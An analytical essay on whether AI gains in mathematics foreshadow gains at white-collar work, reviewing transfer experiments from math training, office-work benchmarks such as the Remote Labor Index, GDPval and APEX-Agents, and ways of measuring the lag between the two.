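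Naam wrote before METR published its findings, and he acknowledged that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. METR saw no strong diminishing returns and no significant bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. But even if Naam is right, office work could change quickly without any explosion, because a few years of progress at double the old pace might be enough.

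It is less clear that mathematics plays a special part in this. Some readers of Hilton's forecast suggested that superhuman mathematicians could develop a theory of why deep learning works, or design better optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. So far the gains seem to come mostly from code and experiments. Rodriguez also reports METR's observation that AI's mathematics scores have not been rising much faster than before, although AI has been solving famous problems. The main evidence of faster AI research thus comes from outside mathematics, and a forecaster who watched only mathematics scores would probably have missed it.

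### What this view predicts

If mathematics matters mainly through AI research, ordinary office work should change little at first and then improve quickly across many professions. Companies have a reason to put AI research first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that "closing the loop" is its core business plan, and reports the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

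Suppose AI needs six more years of progress, at the old pace, to do some kind of office work well. If research runs at twice that pace in the first year and four times that pace in the second, AI gets there in two years. An employer who tries it after the first year, when it has made only a third of that progress, may conclude that it still isn't good enough, even though the rest will come within another year.

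The lag between mathematics and office work would shrink as AI research accelerated, so past lags would be a poor guide to future ones. Someone who had watched office work trail mathematics by three years might expect another three-year lag just before the gap closed. Mathematics would then fail the economists' requirement of a fairly stable lead, even if its progress had been a correct sign that office work would change.

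Measures of the pace of AI research would give a better forecast. If Anthropic keeps up the doubled pace that METR found, between October 2025 and October 2027 it will make as much progress as it would have made in about four years at the previous pace. By then, AI should be improving at messy office work clearly faster than before. If progress has sped up only on easily graded tasks, faster AI research will not have had the broad effect that this view depends on.

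## Whether training on mathematics improves other abilities

According to the preview view, a model that gets better at mathematics should get better at other work as a result. Jacob Hilton, who argues that mathematics is ahead of other work because its answers can be checked, expects only a little of this improvement. Researchers can investigate the disagreement with a transfer experiment, in which they test a model in several subjects, train it further on mathematics alone, and test it again.

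Suppose that after training on mathematics, the model's score in mathematics rises from 40% to 70% and its score on questions about contracts rises from 50% to 56%. The training included no contract questions, so the six-point gain on them is transfer. If the contract score had fallen to 45% instead, the training would have damaged an ability the model already had, which researchers call forgetting. Comparing an AI company's new model with its old one can't isolate these effects, because the two usually differ in size, data and training method.

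Whether training on mathematics improves other abilities depends largely on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the wording of finished solutions, usually written by a stronger model. Reinforcement learning trains it on its own successful attempts instead.

### Copying solutions or finding them

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. The researchers started with Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They fine-tuned one copy on long solutions from a larger Qwen model and trained another with reinforcement learning. They then tested the models on three groups of four benchmarks: mathematics, other reasoning (programming, graduate-level science, planning and medical exams), and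 tasks that need little reasoning. The table gives the scores, in percent, for mathematics and for the tasks that need little reasoning.

| Test | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 (mixed mathematics problems) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
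| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| CoQA (conversation about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The fine-tuned copy and the copy trained by reinforcement learning both became far better at contest mathematics. The copy trained by reinforcement learning also improved at all four tasks that need little reasoning, but the fine-tuned copy got worse at all of them. The fine-tuned copy would probably make a worse office assistant than the original, since it followed 42% of instructions correctly instead of 69%.

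Huan and colleagues summarise such results in a transferability index:

index = 100 × (average relative gain on the other tests) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

Reinforcement learning raised the AIME 2024 score from 13.0 to 55.7, a relative gain (the change divided by the starting score) of 328%. The gains on the other three mathematics tests were 309%, 45% and 21%, for an average of 175.9% across the four. On the tasks that need little reasoning, the gains were 182%, 9%, 1% and 14%, an average of 51.6%. The index is the second average as a percentage of the first, or 29.3, which means these tasks improved about three-tenths as much as mathematics in relative terms.

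Most of that comes from CoQA, where the score started at 10%, so a rise of 18 points counts as 182%. Without CoQA, the index would be about 5. A score of 10% also looks too low for a model of this size, which could probably answer many of the questions but not in a form the test could mark. The same problem must explain part of the fine-tuned copy's collapse on HaluEval, where guessing at the yes-or-no questions would get about half of them right.

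Answer format can greatly affect a model's score on a math benchmark. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model that scored 13% on MATH-500, largely because it ignored the required answer template. Fine-tuning taught it the template and raised the score to 55%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 65%. Employers also want an assistant to follow the required format, but teaching it to do so is much easier than teaching it to reason.

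For other reasoning tasks, Huan and colleagues report an index of 79.6 with reinforcement learning and 68.6 with fine-tuning, but the scores in their table give about 84 and 86, which would erase reinforcement learning's advantage. The index depends mainly on a planning test where the original model scored 10.7% and both trained copies scored over 65%. The methods differ more clearly in programming, where the score rose from 29.7% to 40.6% with reinforcement learning and fell to 21.9% with fine-tuning.

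The index is a ratio, so it can also mislead when a model gains little in mathematics. The separate scores are a better guide. A third copy, fine-tuned on short answers, improved by only 18% in mathematics and lost 45% on the tasks that need little reasoning, which gives it an index of −250. The copy fine-tuned on long solutions lost 65% on those tasks, but its index is only −41 because it improved much more in mathematics.

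One of the researchers' examples shows how fine-tuning harms a model. They asked for a resignation email and checked how the original model would have ranked each word or part of a word in the replies. Only 14 had changed rank after reinforcement learning, compared with 158 after fine-tuning, including "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively", which belong in the working of a mathematics problem. Reinforcement learning probably disturbs a model less because the model learns from text it wrote itself.

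The same contrast mostly holds among public models. All nine fine-tuned models that Huan and colleagues list have a negative index on tasks that need little reasoning, while five of the six trained by reinforcement learning have a positive one. The exception, DAPO-Qwen-32B, scores −6.8, below the two best fine-tuned models (−3.1 and −6.7). The public models differ in their starting points and data as well as their training method, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment.

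### Law, finance and medicine

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested subjects closer to white-collar work. Its 16 benchmarks include legal, financial and medical questions as well as mathematics and programming. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, each on 40,000 problems from one area: mathematics, programming or knowledge-heavy subjects.

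The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost an average of 1.8 points in other areas. Programming scores mostly rose, with one test going from 17.5% to 20.3%. The legal score barely changed, from 58.6% to 58.5%, and the financial score fell from 52.0% to 44.7%. One medical test rose by two points and another fell by three.

The copy trained on knowledge-heavy questions also got worse at them, scoring 41.4% on finance, lower than the copy trained on mathematics. Since even direct practice didn't help, we can't conclude from these results that mathematics in particular is a poor guide to progress in law or finance. A model this small may not know enough about finance for better reasoning to make much difference.

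The result reversed when Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training with a different starting model, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The model gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 outside it. Its score on a medical exam rose from 20.1% to 53.5%. Mathematics problems can't have taught it that much medicine, so it had probably learned to think before answering, or to answer in the right format.

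They also compared 18 public models with the versions their developers had started from. On average, these models gained 2.9 points in the areas they were trained on and lost 3.2 points elsewhere. Those trained on mathematics, programming or both gained 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in programming, but lost 0.3 on knowledge-heavy questions.

Hu and colleagues think skills transfer between subjects that require similar kinds of reasoning. To measure the similarity, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 tasks and had GPT-4o label each step of its reasoning as one of eight types, such as planning, setting up the problem, carrying out a step or checking. They then compared how often each type appeared in two subjects, using the Jeffreys divergence:

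J = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of steps of type i in the two subjects, and J is zero if the shares are identical. Suppose there were only two types of step, planning and calculating. If the steps were half planning and half calculating in one subject, and 70% planning and 30% calculating in the other, J would be 0.2 × ln(0.7/0.5) + (−0.2) × ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.17.

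The real figure for mathematics and programming is close to that, at 0.18. It is 0.29 for mathematics and knowledge-heavy questions, and 0.69 for programming and knowledge-heavy questions. The low figure for mathematics and programming fits the finding that training on one often helps with the other. But mathematics is also much closer than programming to the knowledge-heavy questions, and neither kind of training helped with those. The measure also doesn't account for the subject of each step. Recalling a theorem and recalling a clause of tax law could both count as setting up the problem, though practice at one gives no knowledge of the other.

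### Longer answers

Fine-tuning does not always harm other reasoning. In *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared five ways of training on mathematics or related material, using models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Both models fine-tuned on short solutions scored lower on six of eight general reasoning tests. After further training on large amounts of mathematical text, one model improved on six of the eight tests and another on four.

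Fine-tuning on long solutions gave much better results. LIMO is a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on only 817 mathematics problems, with solutions that include self-checking and correction. It scored higher than the original model on all six general reasoning tests that Zhou and colleagues gave it. Its score rose from 26.4% to 44.5% on logic puzzles and from 65.4% to 73.1% on another test of logical reasoning.

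So few problems can't have taught a large model much that it didn't already know, but they did make its answers longer. On the second of those logic tests, the average answer grew from 414 tokens to 2,303. To find out whether length mattered, the researchers took s1.1, a similar model trained mostly on mathematics, and had GPT-4o shorten the solutions in its training data. s1.1 had beaten the original model on five of the six tests, but when trained on the shortened solutions it did worse than the original on five. Mathematics seems to have taught these models to work through a problem slowly and check the result, which helps with many kinds of problem but also makes every answer take more computation.

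These results partly agree with those of Huan and colleagues. Both groups tested LIMO and the 32-billion-parameter s1.1 and found that the models improved at other kinds of reasoning. Huan and colleagues also tested tasks that need little reasoning, and both models got worse at them. Long deliberation helps with a logic puzzle, but it can interfere with following a simple instruction, such as writing an email with the title in a particular kind of bracket.

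The results for reinforcement learning are harder to reconcile. Zhou and colleagues found that the scores of a 32-billion-parameter model trained this way on mathematics rose from 54.8% to 63.9% in logical reasoning and from 79.8% to 91.4% in programming, but stayed at 53.0% in graduate-level science. These gains are consistent with those in the 14-billion-parameter experiment, but Hu and colleagues found no general improvement in their main experiment.

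The starting models may explain the difference. The small model in *Breaking Barriers* had already learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1, an earlier reasoning model, but the models that gained most had not. Initial training on mathematics may teach a model to reason carefully about anything, while later training may mostly teach it more mathematics. That would explain why the Llama model, which had not learned to reason at length, also improved outside mathematics.

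It would also explain why the small model got better at mathematics and worse elsewhere as training continued. Its gain in mathematics grew from 1.7 points after 100 steps to 4.7 after 1,200, while its loss elsewhere grew from 0.3 points to 1.5.

This explanation does not fit every result. *When Domains Interact* (2026) used a 4-billion-parameter base model, which should have had much to learn about reasoning. Training on other subjects improved the model's science answers somewhat but hardly changed its performance on logic and puzzles, where LIMO had improved most. LIMO started from a model eight times larger, so size may also matter.

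In the same study, training on any of four subjects improved mathematics. Hu and colleagues also found that their copy trained on knowledge-heavy questions got better at mathematics. If training on other subjects improves mathematics more easily than training on mathematics improves other subjects, then mathematics training is a poor way to improve a model's legal reasoning. But a mathematics score could still be a useful gauge of general progress, because many kinds of training would raise it.

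### Newer models and more realistic tasks

In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Kong, Gu and colleagues (2026) took a newer model with 35 billion parameters and trained it only on mathematical proofs. They then tested it on two skills that office workers also use: finding information through repeated searches, and learning unfamiliar rules or facts from documents supplied with a task.

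A version trained on proofs without reference material improved from 55.7% to 68.5% in mathematics. It gained 1.4 points on learning from documents and lost 1.6 on searching. Another version, which could search and read a textbook while working on each proof, improved from 51.5% to 79.5% in mathematics. It gained 2.3 points on learning from documents and 1.7 on searching. Since its training included looking things up, its better search score may have little to do with mathematics. After training, it still succeeded at only 17.1% of the tasks that required learning from documents.

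All five versions in the study got worse at the part of the document test that requires following a set procedure. Kong and colleagues suggest that training on proofs rewards a valid argument, whereas these tasks reward doing each step as prescribed. A lot of office work is like this, for example processing an insurance claim in the order the company's rules require. But the losses were only 0.2 to 1.7 points, and the researchers measured all five versions against the same original score. If that score was slightly high by chance, all five would appear to have got worse.

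*ROSS* (2026) reports more consistent gains from a model that had already had reinforcement learning on mathematics. Further training on selected examples of the model's own mathematical work raised its scores by 2.2 and 3.9 points on two programming tests, 1.3 on following instructions and 1.5 on using software tools over several turns. These gains are small, but they show that extra training on mathematics need not damage a model's ability to follow instructions.

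The largest of the newer experiments on office tasks tested transfer in the other direction, from office work to software engineering. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. The model learned first from another model's successful attempts, then by reinforcement learning, with a program checking each result. On 40 office tasks held back from training, its success rate rose from 10% to 27.5% (from 4 tasks to 11). Its score on a software engineering benchmark also rose, from 20.5% to 26.3%, although the training tasks included no software engineering.

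The trained model ran formal tests in 73% of its programming attempts, up from 37.5%. It had apparently learned from office work to check whether it had finished the job. Training on mathematics might teach this too, but the experiment didn't include a copy of the model trained on mathematics. The experiment was also a single training run by Surge AI, which sells training data and would benefit if office tasks proved valuable for training.

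*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) also covers long tasks, but only in programming. After training on 1,700 programming tasks, the model Kimi K2.7 Code needed a median of 98 steps on one outside benchmark, down from 150. Taking fewer steps would also make an office agent cheaper to run, but this experiment can't show whether training on mathematics would produce the same improvement.

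None of these experiments trains a model on mathematics alone and tests it on work that people are paid to do. The legal, financial and medical benchmarks mostly consist of questions about professional subjects, and answering those is much narrower than practising a profession. A more useful experiment would train two copies of the same model with the same computing budget, one on office work and the other on proofs, and test both on the 40 held-back office tasks. If the copy trained on proofs improved nearly as much as the other, that would be strong evidence for the preview view.

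### From small models to frontier models

The losses in these experiments are probably weak evidence about frontier models, the most capable ones available, because developers train those models on many subjects together. If training on mathematics made a model much worse at following instructions, its developer would notice and give it more practice at that.

Small experiments don't reproduce this kind of training well. Hu and colleagues also trained a copy of their small model on 13,333 problems from each of their three areas. The copy gained 1.9 points in programming but lost 3.6 in mathematics and 2.2 on knowledge-heavy questions. Frontier developers have better ways of combining subjects, since their models have improved at all three.

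We also can't safely extrapolate from the effect of model size. Huan and colleagues compared the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of s1.1, which shared a training recipe. The smaller model had an index of −25 on other reasoning tasks and −166 on tasks that need little reasoning, while the larger model had indices of +13 and −37. But Hu and colleagues compared several pairs of smaller and larger models and found no clear improvement in transfer. Neither group tested a model close to the size of a frontier model.

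The limited gains are more likely than the losses to carry over to frontier models. The largest improvements came when a model first learned to reason at length, which frontier models were already doing before their 2025 Olympiad results. To improve their office work further, more mathematics training would have to teach them something else, such as how to follow a plan for several days. This is possible, because developers now train on much harder and longer problems than any in these experiments, but the experiments provide no evidence for it.

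If a company only adds more mathematics to its model's training, a forecaster should therefore expect some improvement in programming and very little in law or finance. Transfer experiments change only the mathematics, so they can't measure progress that could improve all of these abilities together.

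## Whether scores in mathematics predict scores on office work

Mathematics scores could still predict scores on office work if general progress in AI raises both. We can look for this relation by comparing models' mathematics scores with their scores on work benchmarks, which consist of tasks that professionals are paid to do, graded against professional standards.

### The main work benchmarks

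The Remote Labor Index (RLI) consists of 240 freelance projects. In one, the client wants a 3D model of some earbuds and five animations of their features; in another, an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for a particular list of instruments. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built the index with the data company Scale AI. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. The average project had taken a professional 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, though the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

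An AI agent works alone from the client's brief and files. Human judges then compare its result with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the judges find the AI's result at least as good, so that a reasonable client would accept it. A nearly acceptable result counts as a failure.

Three people judge each project and the majority decides. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives their rate of agreement as 94.4%, but high agreement is weak evidence of reliable judging when almost every project fails. Two judges who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time.

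The index leaves out work that involves talking to clients and work whose results take months to appear. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, also point out that the judges must be able to see or hear the result, so the projects lean towards design, video and audio. AI models are generally weaker at these than at text. So the index is a better guide to what AI can do for an animator than for an accountant.

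GDPval and APEX-Agents are closer to ordinary office work. For GDPval, OpenAI started with the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP, picked 44 occupations in which people work mainly on computers, and had experts write 30 tasks for each. One task is to prepare a price quote for a customer of a medical equipment maker. The company Mercor built APEX-Agents from tasks written by investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The agent has to find the relevant documents among duplicate files and unrelated projects, as a new employee might. Mercor also used language models to make the tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham can't tell whether the harder tasks still represent normal work.

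| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 | 1,320 | 480 |
| Average time for a professional | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Grading | People compare the AI's work with a professional's | Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's | An AI checks the answer against a list of facts |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |
| Latest best score | 15.8% | over 85% | 75.5% |

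The GDPval scores include ties. In February, judges preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work to the expert's in 60% of tasks and called 14% a tie. The latest GDPval figure comes from Timothy B. Lee's essay on simulation. The latest APEX-Agents score, from Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, is Claude Sonnet 5.5's. Claude Opus 5.5 follows with 73.5%, but both scores have a margin of error of almost five points, so Opus may be the better of the two. Mercor has moved to version 1.1 of the test, so changes to the tasks may explain part of the rise from 30%.

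Agents' Last Exam tests assignments that take several steps, and gives partial credit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 59.3% in September. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra in November and beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points. If all these scores use the same scale, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 64.5% and Fable 5.2 about 59%. The comparison with Fable is not exact, because its score covers 113 of the 122 tasks.

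Epoch AI's own test has fewer kinds of task, all taken from its staff's regular work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models jobs such as designing a chart or planning a research project, and graded the results as they would a colleague's work. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would need 100% before handing over a task. It had already handed over part of one, basic chart-making, and removed that task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time. Removing tasks that AI has mastered makes sense for an employer, but it will make the average score understate progress.

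### From 2.5% to 15.8%

When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or 6 of 240 projects. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 4.17%, or 10 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* then reported rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. By July 2026, the best rate had risen more than sixfold in about nine months, but the best agent still failed at about five projects in six.

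The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Fable 5's rate as 16.1%. The judges had evaluated only 218 of its 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model, and 16.1% matches 35 successes out of 218. The rate would have dropped to 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects. The 15.8% figure matches 38 successes out of 240, so the judges probably scored the missing projects later and accepted three of them. With only 240 projects, either figure has a margin of error of more than four points, so the difference between them doesn't matter to a forecaster.

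The early part of the series is even less precise. The rise from 2.5% to 4.17% came from four projects. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released after the index came out, scored 1.25%, only one project below the older GPT-5.

The bigger problem is that the models worked under different conditions. Brand and Burnham report that the first models had one hour per project, a budget of at most $30, and little of the software they needed. The index's developers gave Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 3.75%, more software and much more time. Opus 4.6 then ran in Claude Cowork, a commercial product.

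For the latest three models, the Center for AI Safety changed the set-up again. Each model now gets up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a powerful graphics processor when a project needs one. A second AI agent reviews the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revises it until the reviewer is satisfied or the budget runs out. The budget is $50 for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more per token.

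The leaderboard still shows the older models' original scores, so we can't tell how much of the rise comes from better models. If the new set-up alone would have raised the 2.5% to 5%, better models account for about a threefold increase instead of a sixfold one. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is easier to interpret because both ran in the same software with the same reviewer. Fable had a larger budget, but the Center for AI Safety chose the budgets so that most projects would finish within them, so the difference is unlikely to explain why Fable succeeded almost twice as often.

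A $150 budget is three-quarters of what a professional charged for the median project, so Fable 5 could complete many small jobs without saving the client much money.

### Comparing models one by one

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra includes five models' scores on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a test of research mathematics. It also includes their scores on two work benchmarks, Agents' Last Exam and AutomationBench, which tests business workflows. The table adds these models' scores on APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index. All figures are percentages.

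| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Agents' Last Exam | AutomationBench | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6 | 59.3 | 41.4 | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2 | 48.7 | 17.4 | – | 15.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8 | – | 31.4 | 68.6 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0 | 53.6 | 18.1 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2 | 55.5 | 26.9 | 65.8 | – |

GPT-6 Astra comes first on every test that OpenAI reports here. Among the other models, scores in mathematics predict scores on office work poorly. Fable 5 is second in mathematics but last on both Agents' Last Exam and AutomationBench. Opus 5 is last in mathematics but second on Agents' Last Exam and third on AutomationBench.

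A rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For n models it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. Four models have scores in both mathematics and Agents' Last Exam. Astra and Sol hold the same place in both rankings, while Fable 5 drops from second to fourth and Opus 5 rises from fourth to second. The squared differences add up to 8, so the correlation is 1 − 48/60, or 0.2. For mathematics and AutomationBench, with five models, it is 0.3.

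These correlations are weak and very uncertain. Shuffling the models at random would give a correlation of at least 0.2 with four models 46% of the time, and at least 0.3 with five models 34% of the time. Leaving out Fable 5 raises the AutomationBench correlation from 0.3 to 0.8. Small differences in mathematics scores also affect the correlations. Fable 5 is ahead of Fable 5.1 by about one problem, and Epoch AI's figure of 88% for Fable 5 would make the two models practically equal.

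The two work benchmarks agree with each other much better than they do with FrontierMath. Agents' Last Exam and AutomationBench rank the four models they share in the same order (Astra, Opus 5, Sol, Fable 5). Two random rankings of four models would match only one time in 24. This suggests that both benchmarks measure something that FrontierMath doesn't, though Sol and Fable 5 are less than a point apart on AutomationBench.

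Other tests of office work give conflicting results. Sol beat Fable 5 by about five points on Agents' Last Exam, and by 47.4% to 35.8% on design tasks that OpenAI wrote for internal use. Sol has no score on the Remote Labor Index, which includes a lot of design work, but GPT-5.5, OpenAI's slightly older model, completed only 15 of the index's projects, while Fable 5 completed 38. OpenAI may have improved its models a great deal between GPT-5.5 and Sol, or the tests may measure different kinds of work. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) also reports mixed results, with Astra ahead by ten points on AutomationBench and Fable 5.1 ahead by 1,662 to 1,562 on AA-Briefcase, another test of professional work.

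If two tests of office work rank models differently, no mathematics score can predict both rankings, so a forecaster who uses mathematics to predict office work has to say which office work they mean.

### What a general capability factor explains

The correlation would be much stronger among models released years apart. GPT-6 Astra is better than the models of 2023 at almost everything, so almost any test would rank it above them. Researchers summarise this pattern with a general capability factor, a single score that is estimated from many benchmarks and accounts for much of the difference between models. The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best-known example.

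In a simple version of the calculation, each model has a capability C and each benchmark has a difficulty D, and the model's expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))),

where s is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer finds the values of C, D and s that best fit all the known scores.

Suppose a mathematics test has a difficulty of 140, an office test has a difficulty of 160, and the slope s is 0.1 for both. A model with a capability of 150 will score 73% on the mathematics test and 27% on the office test. A later model with a capability of 170 will score 95% on the mathematics test and 73% on the office test. If capability rises by 10 points a year, office scores will reach any given level exactly two years after mathematics scores do. Mathematics would be an excellent leading indicator,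 even if training on mathematics never improved any other skill.

The lag is that regular only because the example gives both tests the same s and assumes that only general capability affects the scores. Epoch's figures show the size of the differences that general capability doesn't explain. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra an overall score of 166, a mathematics score of 170 and a software engineering score of 164. Claude Fable 5.1 has a lower overall score, 164, but scores 167 in software engineering. Astra is therefore 4 points better at mathematics than its overall score suggests and 2 points worse at software engineering.

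Four points would hardly matter in a comparison with a model from 2023, but among the best models, Astra leads Fable 5.1 by only two points overall. At that level, differences between fields are as large as overall differences between models, so ranking two current models by mathematics can easily put them in the wrong order. This probably explains much of the weak correlation in OpenAI's table. Astra's successor seems to have a similar profile. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on its test of eleven valuable fields but calls it bad at software engineering.

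Epoch's index is also limited as a guide to employment because it shows which model is probably better at most things, but not whether that model is good enough for an employer's needs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the model behind both products wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Yet Fable 5.2, which is near the top of the index, fell short of Epoch's standard for employees in Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

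### Two lines that both go up

The general factor also makes it easy to find a high correlation that means very little. Suppose the best mathematics scores in five successive quarters are 10, 30, 40, 60 and 70, and the best office scores are 5, 10, 25, 30 and 45. Their ordinary correlation is 0.96, but only because both series rose.

The quarterly changes are more informative. Mathematics scores rose by 20, 10, 20 and 10 points, while office-work scores rose by 5, 15, 5 and 15. Office-work scores rose less in the quarters when mathematics scores rose more, and the correlation between the changes is −1.

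The result reverses again if we allow for a delay. In this invented example, mathematics gains of 20, 10 and 20 come one quarter before office gains of 15, 5 and 15, so the correlation between each mathematics gain and the next quarter's office gain is 1. A leading indicator should show this kind of pattern. But the correlation rests on only three pairs of numbers, and the real series are barely longer. With so little data, anyone who tries delays of one, two, three and four quarters will probably find one that fits by accident.

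Scores in mathematics and office work rose together between two OpenAI models but moved in opposite directions between two Anthropic models. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's scores rose by about 15 points in mathematics, 6 on Agents' Last Exam and 23 on AutomationBench. From Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, Anthropic's score fell slightly in mathematics but rose from 17.4% to 31.4% on AutomationBench. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 reached 51.4% in November, behind Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 53.9%.

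Anthropic's score on business workflows tripled in about five months, after its mathematics score had almost reached the maximum. The scores are consistent with office work catching up to mathematics after a lag, but also with Anthropic simply having begun to train its models on business workflows. FrontierMath can no longer help to choose between these explanations because scores on it have so little room left to rise.

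### Measuring the lag

The obvious way to measure the lag is to compare the dates when scores in mathematics and office work first reached the same percentage. The table does this for FrontierMath Tier 4 and three work benchmarks.

| Level | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Work benchmark | Lag of office work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | July 2025 | Remote Labor Index, between February and July 2026 | 7 to 12 months |
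| 74% | June 2026 | GDPval, by February 2026 | at least 4 months *ahead* |
| 75% | June 2026 | APEX-Agents, September 2026 | about 3 months |

Depending on the benchmark, AI scores on office work are up to a year behind scores in mathematics or several months ahead of them. The dates are approximate, and Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath just as scores on it passed 74%, but more precise dates would not make the three estimates of the gap agree.

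Scores in mathematics and office work disagree because the people who write each test decide how hard it is, so equal percentages are not equal achievements. Epoch AI chose Tier 4 problems that would challenge specialists, whereas OpenAI chose GDPval tasks that experts do in about a day. Suppose a model completes 5 of 100 hard projects. Adding 100 easy projects that it also completes would raise its score from 5% to 52.5% without any change in the model.

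*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) shows how much the design of a test can lower scores. The test was written for the best models available in November and covers fields such as finance, law and chip design. The top score was 12%, while the best models at the time were scoring over 75% on APEX-Agents, which also covers finance and law. AI in office work looks more than a year behind mathematics if judged by the 12% score, but only months behind if judged by the 75% score.

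Scores on office work also depend on how a benchmark grades partly finished assignments. Agents' Last Exam gives partial credit, while the Remote Labor Index gives none. If a project has ten requirements and the AI meets each one independently with probability p, it meets all ten with probability p¹⁰. A model that meets 69% of requirements will then complete about 2.5% of projects, and one that meets 83% will complete about 15.5%. The improvement looks modest with partial credit, but without it the score rises more than sixfold. To complete half the projects, the model would need to meet about 93% of requirements.

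Real requirements are not independent, since a model that can't use a design program will fail several at once. The calculation still suggests that the Remote Labor Index could rise very quickly from here even if the underlying ability doesn't improve any faster. The scoring rule could have badly misled a forecaster who saw the index at 2.5% and concluded that freelance work was decades behind mathematics.

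The lag would be more meaningful if we measured it between the dates when AI reached a level that describes an achievement, such as matching a competent professional on half of a fair sample of tasks. AI had reached that level on GDPval by February 2026, at least for tasks that come with clear instructions and all the necessary files. It is still well short of it on freelance projects. In mathematics, AI reached it long ago on contest problems but has not reached it on the open problems in Epoch's Erdős test. The lag therefore depends on which mathematics we compare with which work, and a single number would hide most of those differences.

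### Comparing the length of tasks

METR compares models by time horizon instead of percentage scores. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. According to Epoch AI, METR found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, such as clicking through a website, than in its main results, which come mostly from software tasks. A model with a horizon of five hours in the main results might have a horizon of only three minutes when it had to use a screen. Both horizons doubled about twice a year.

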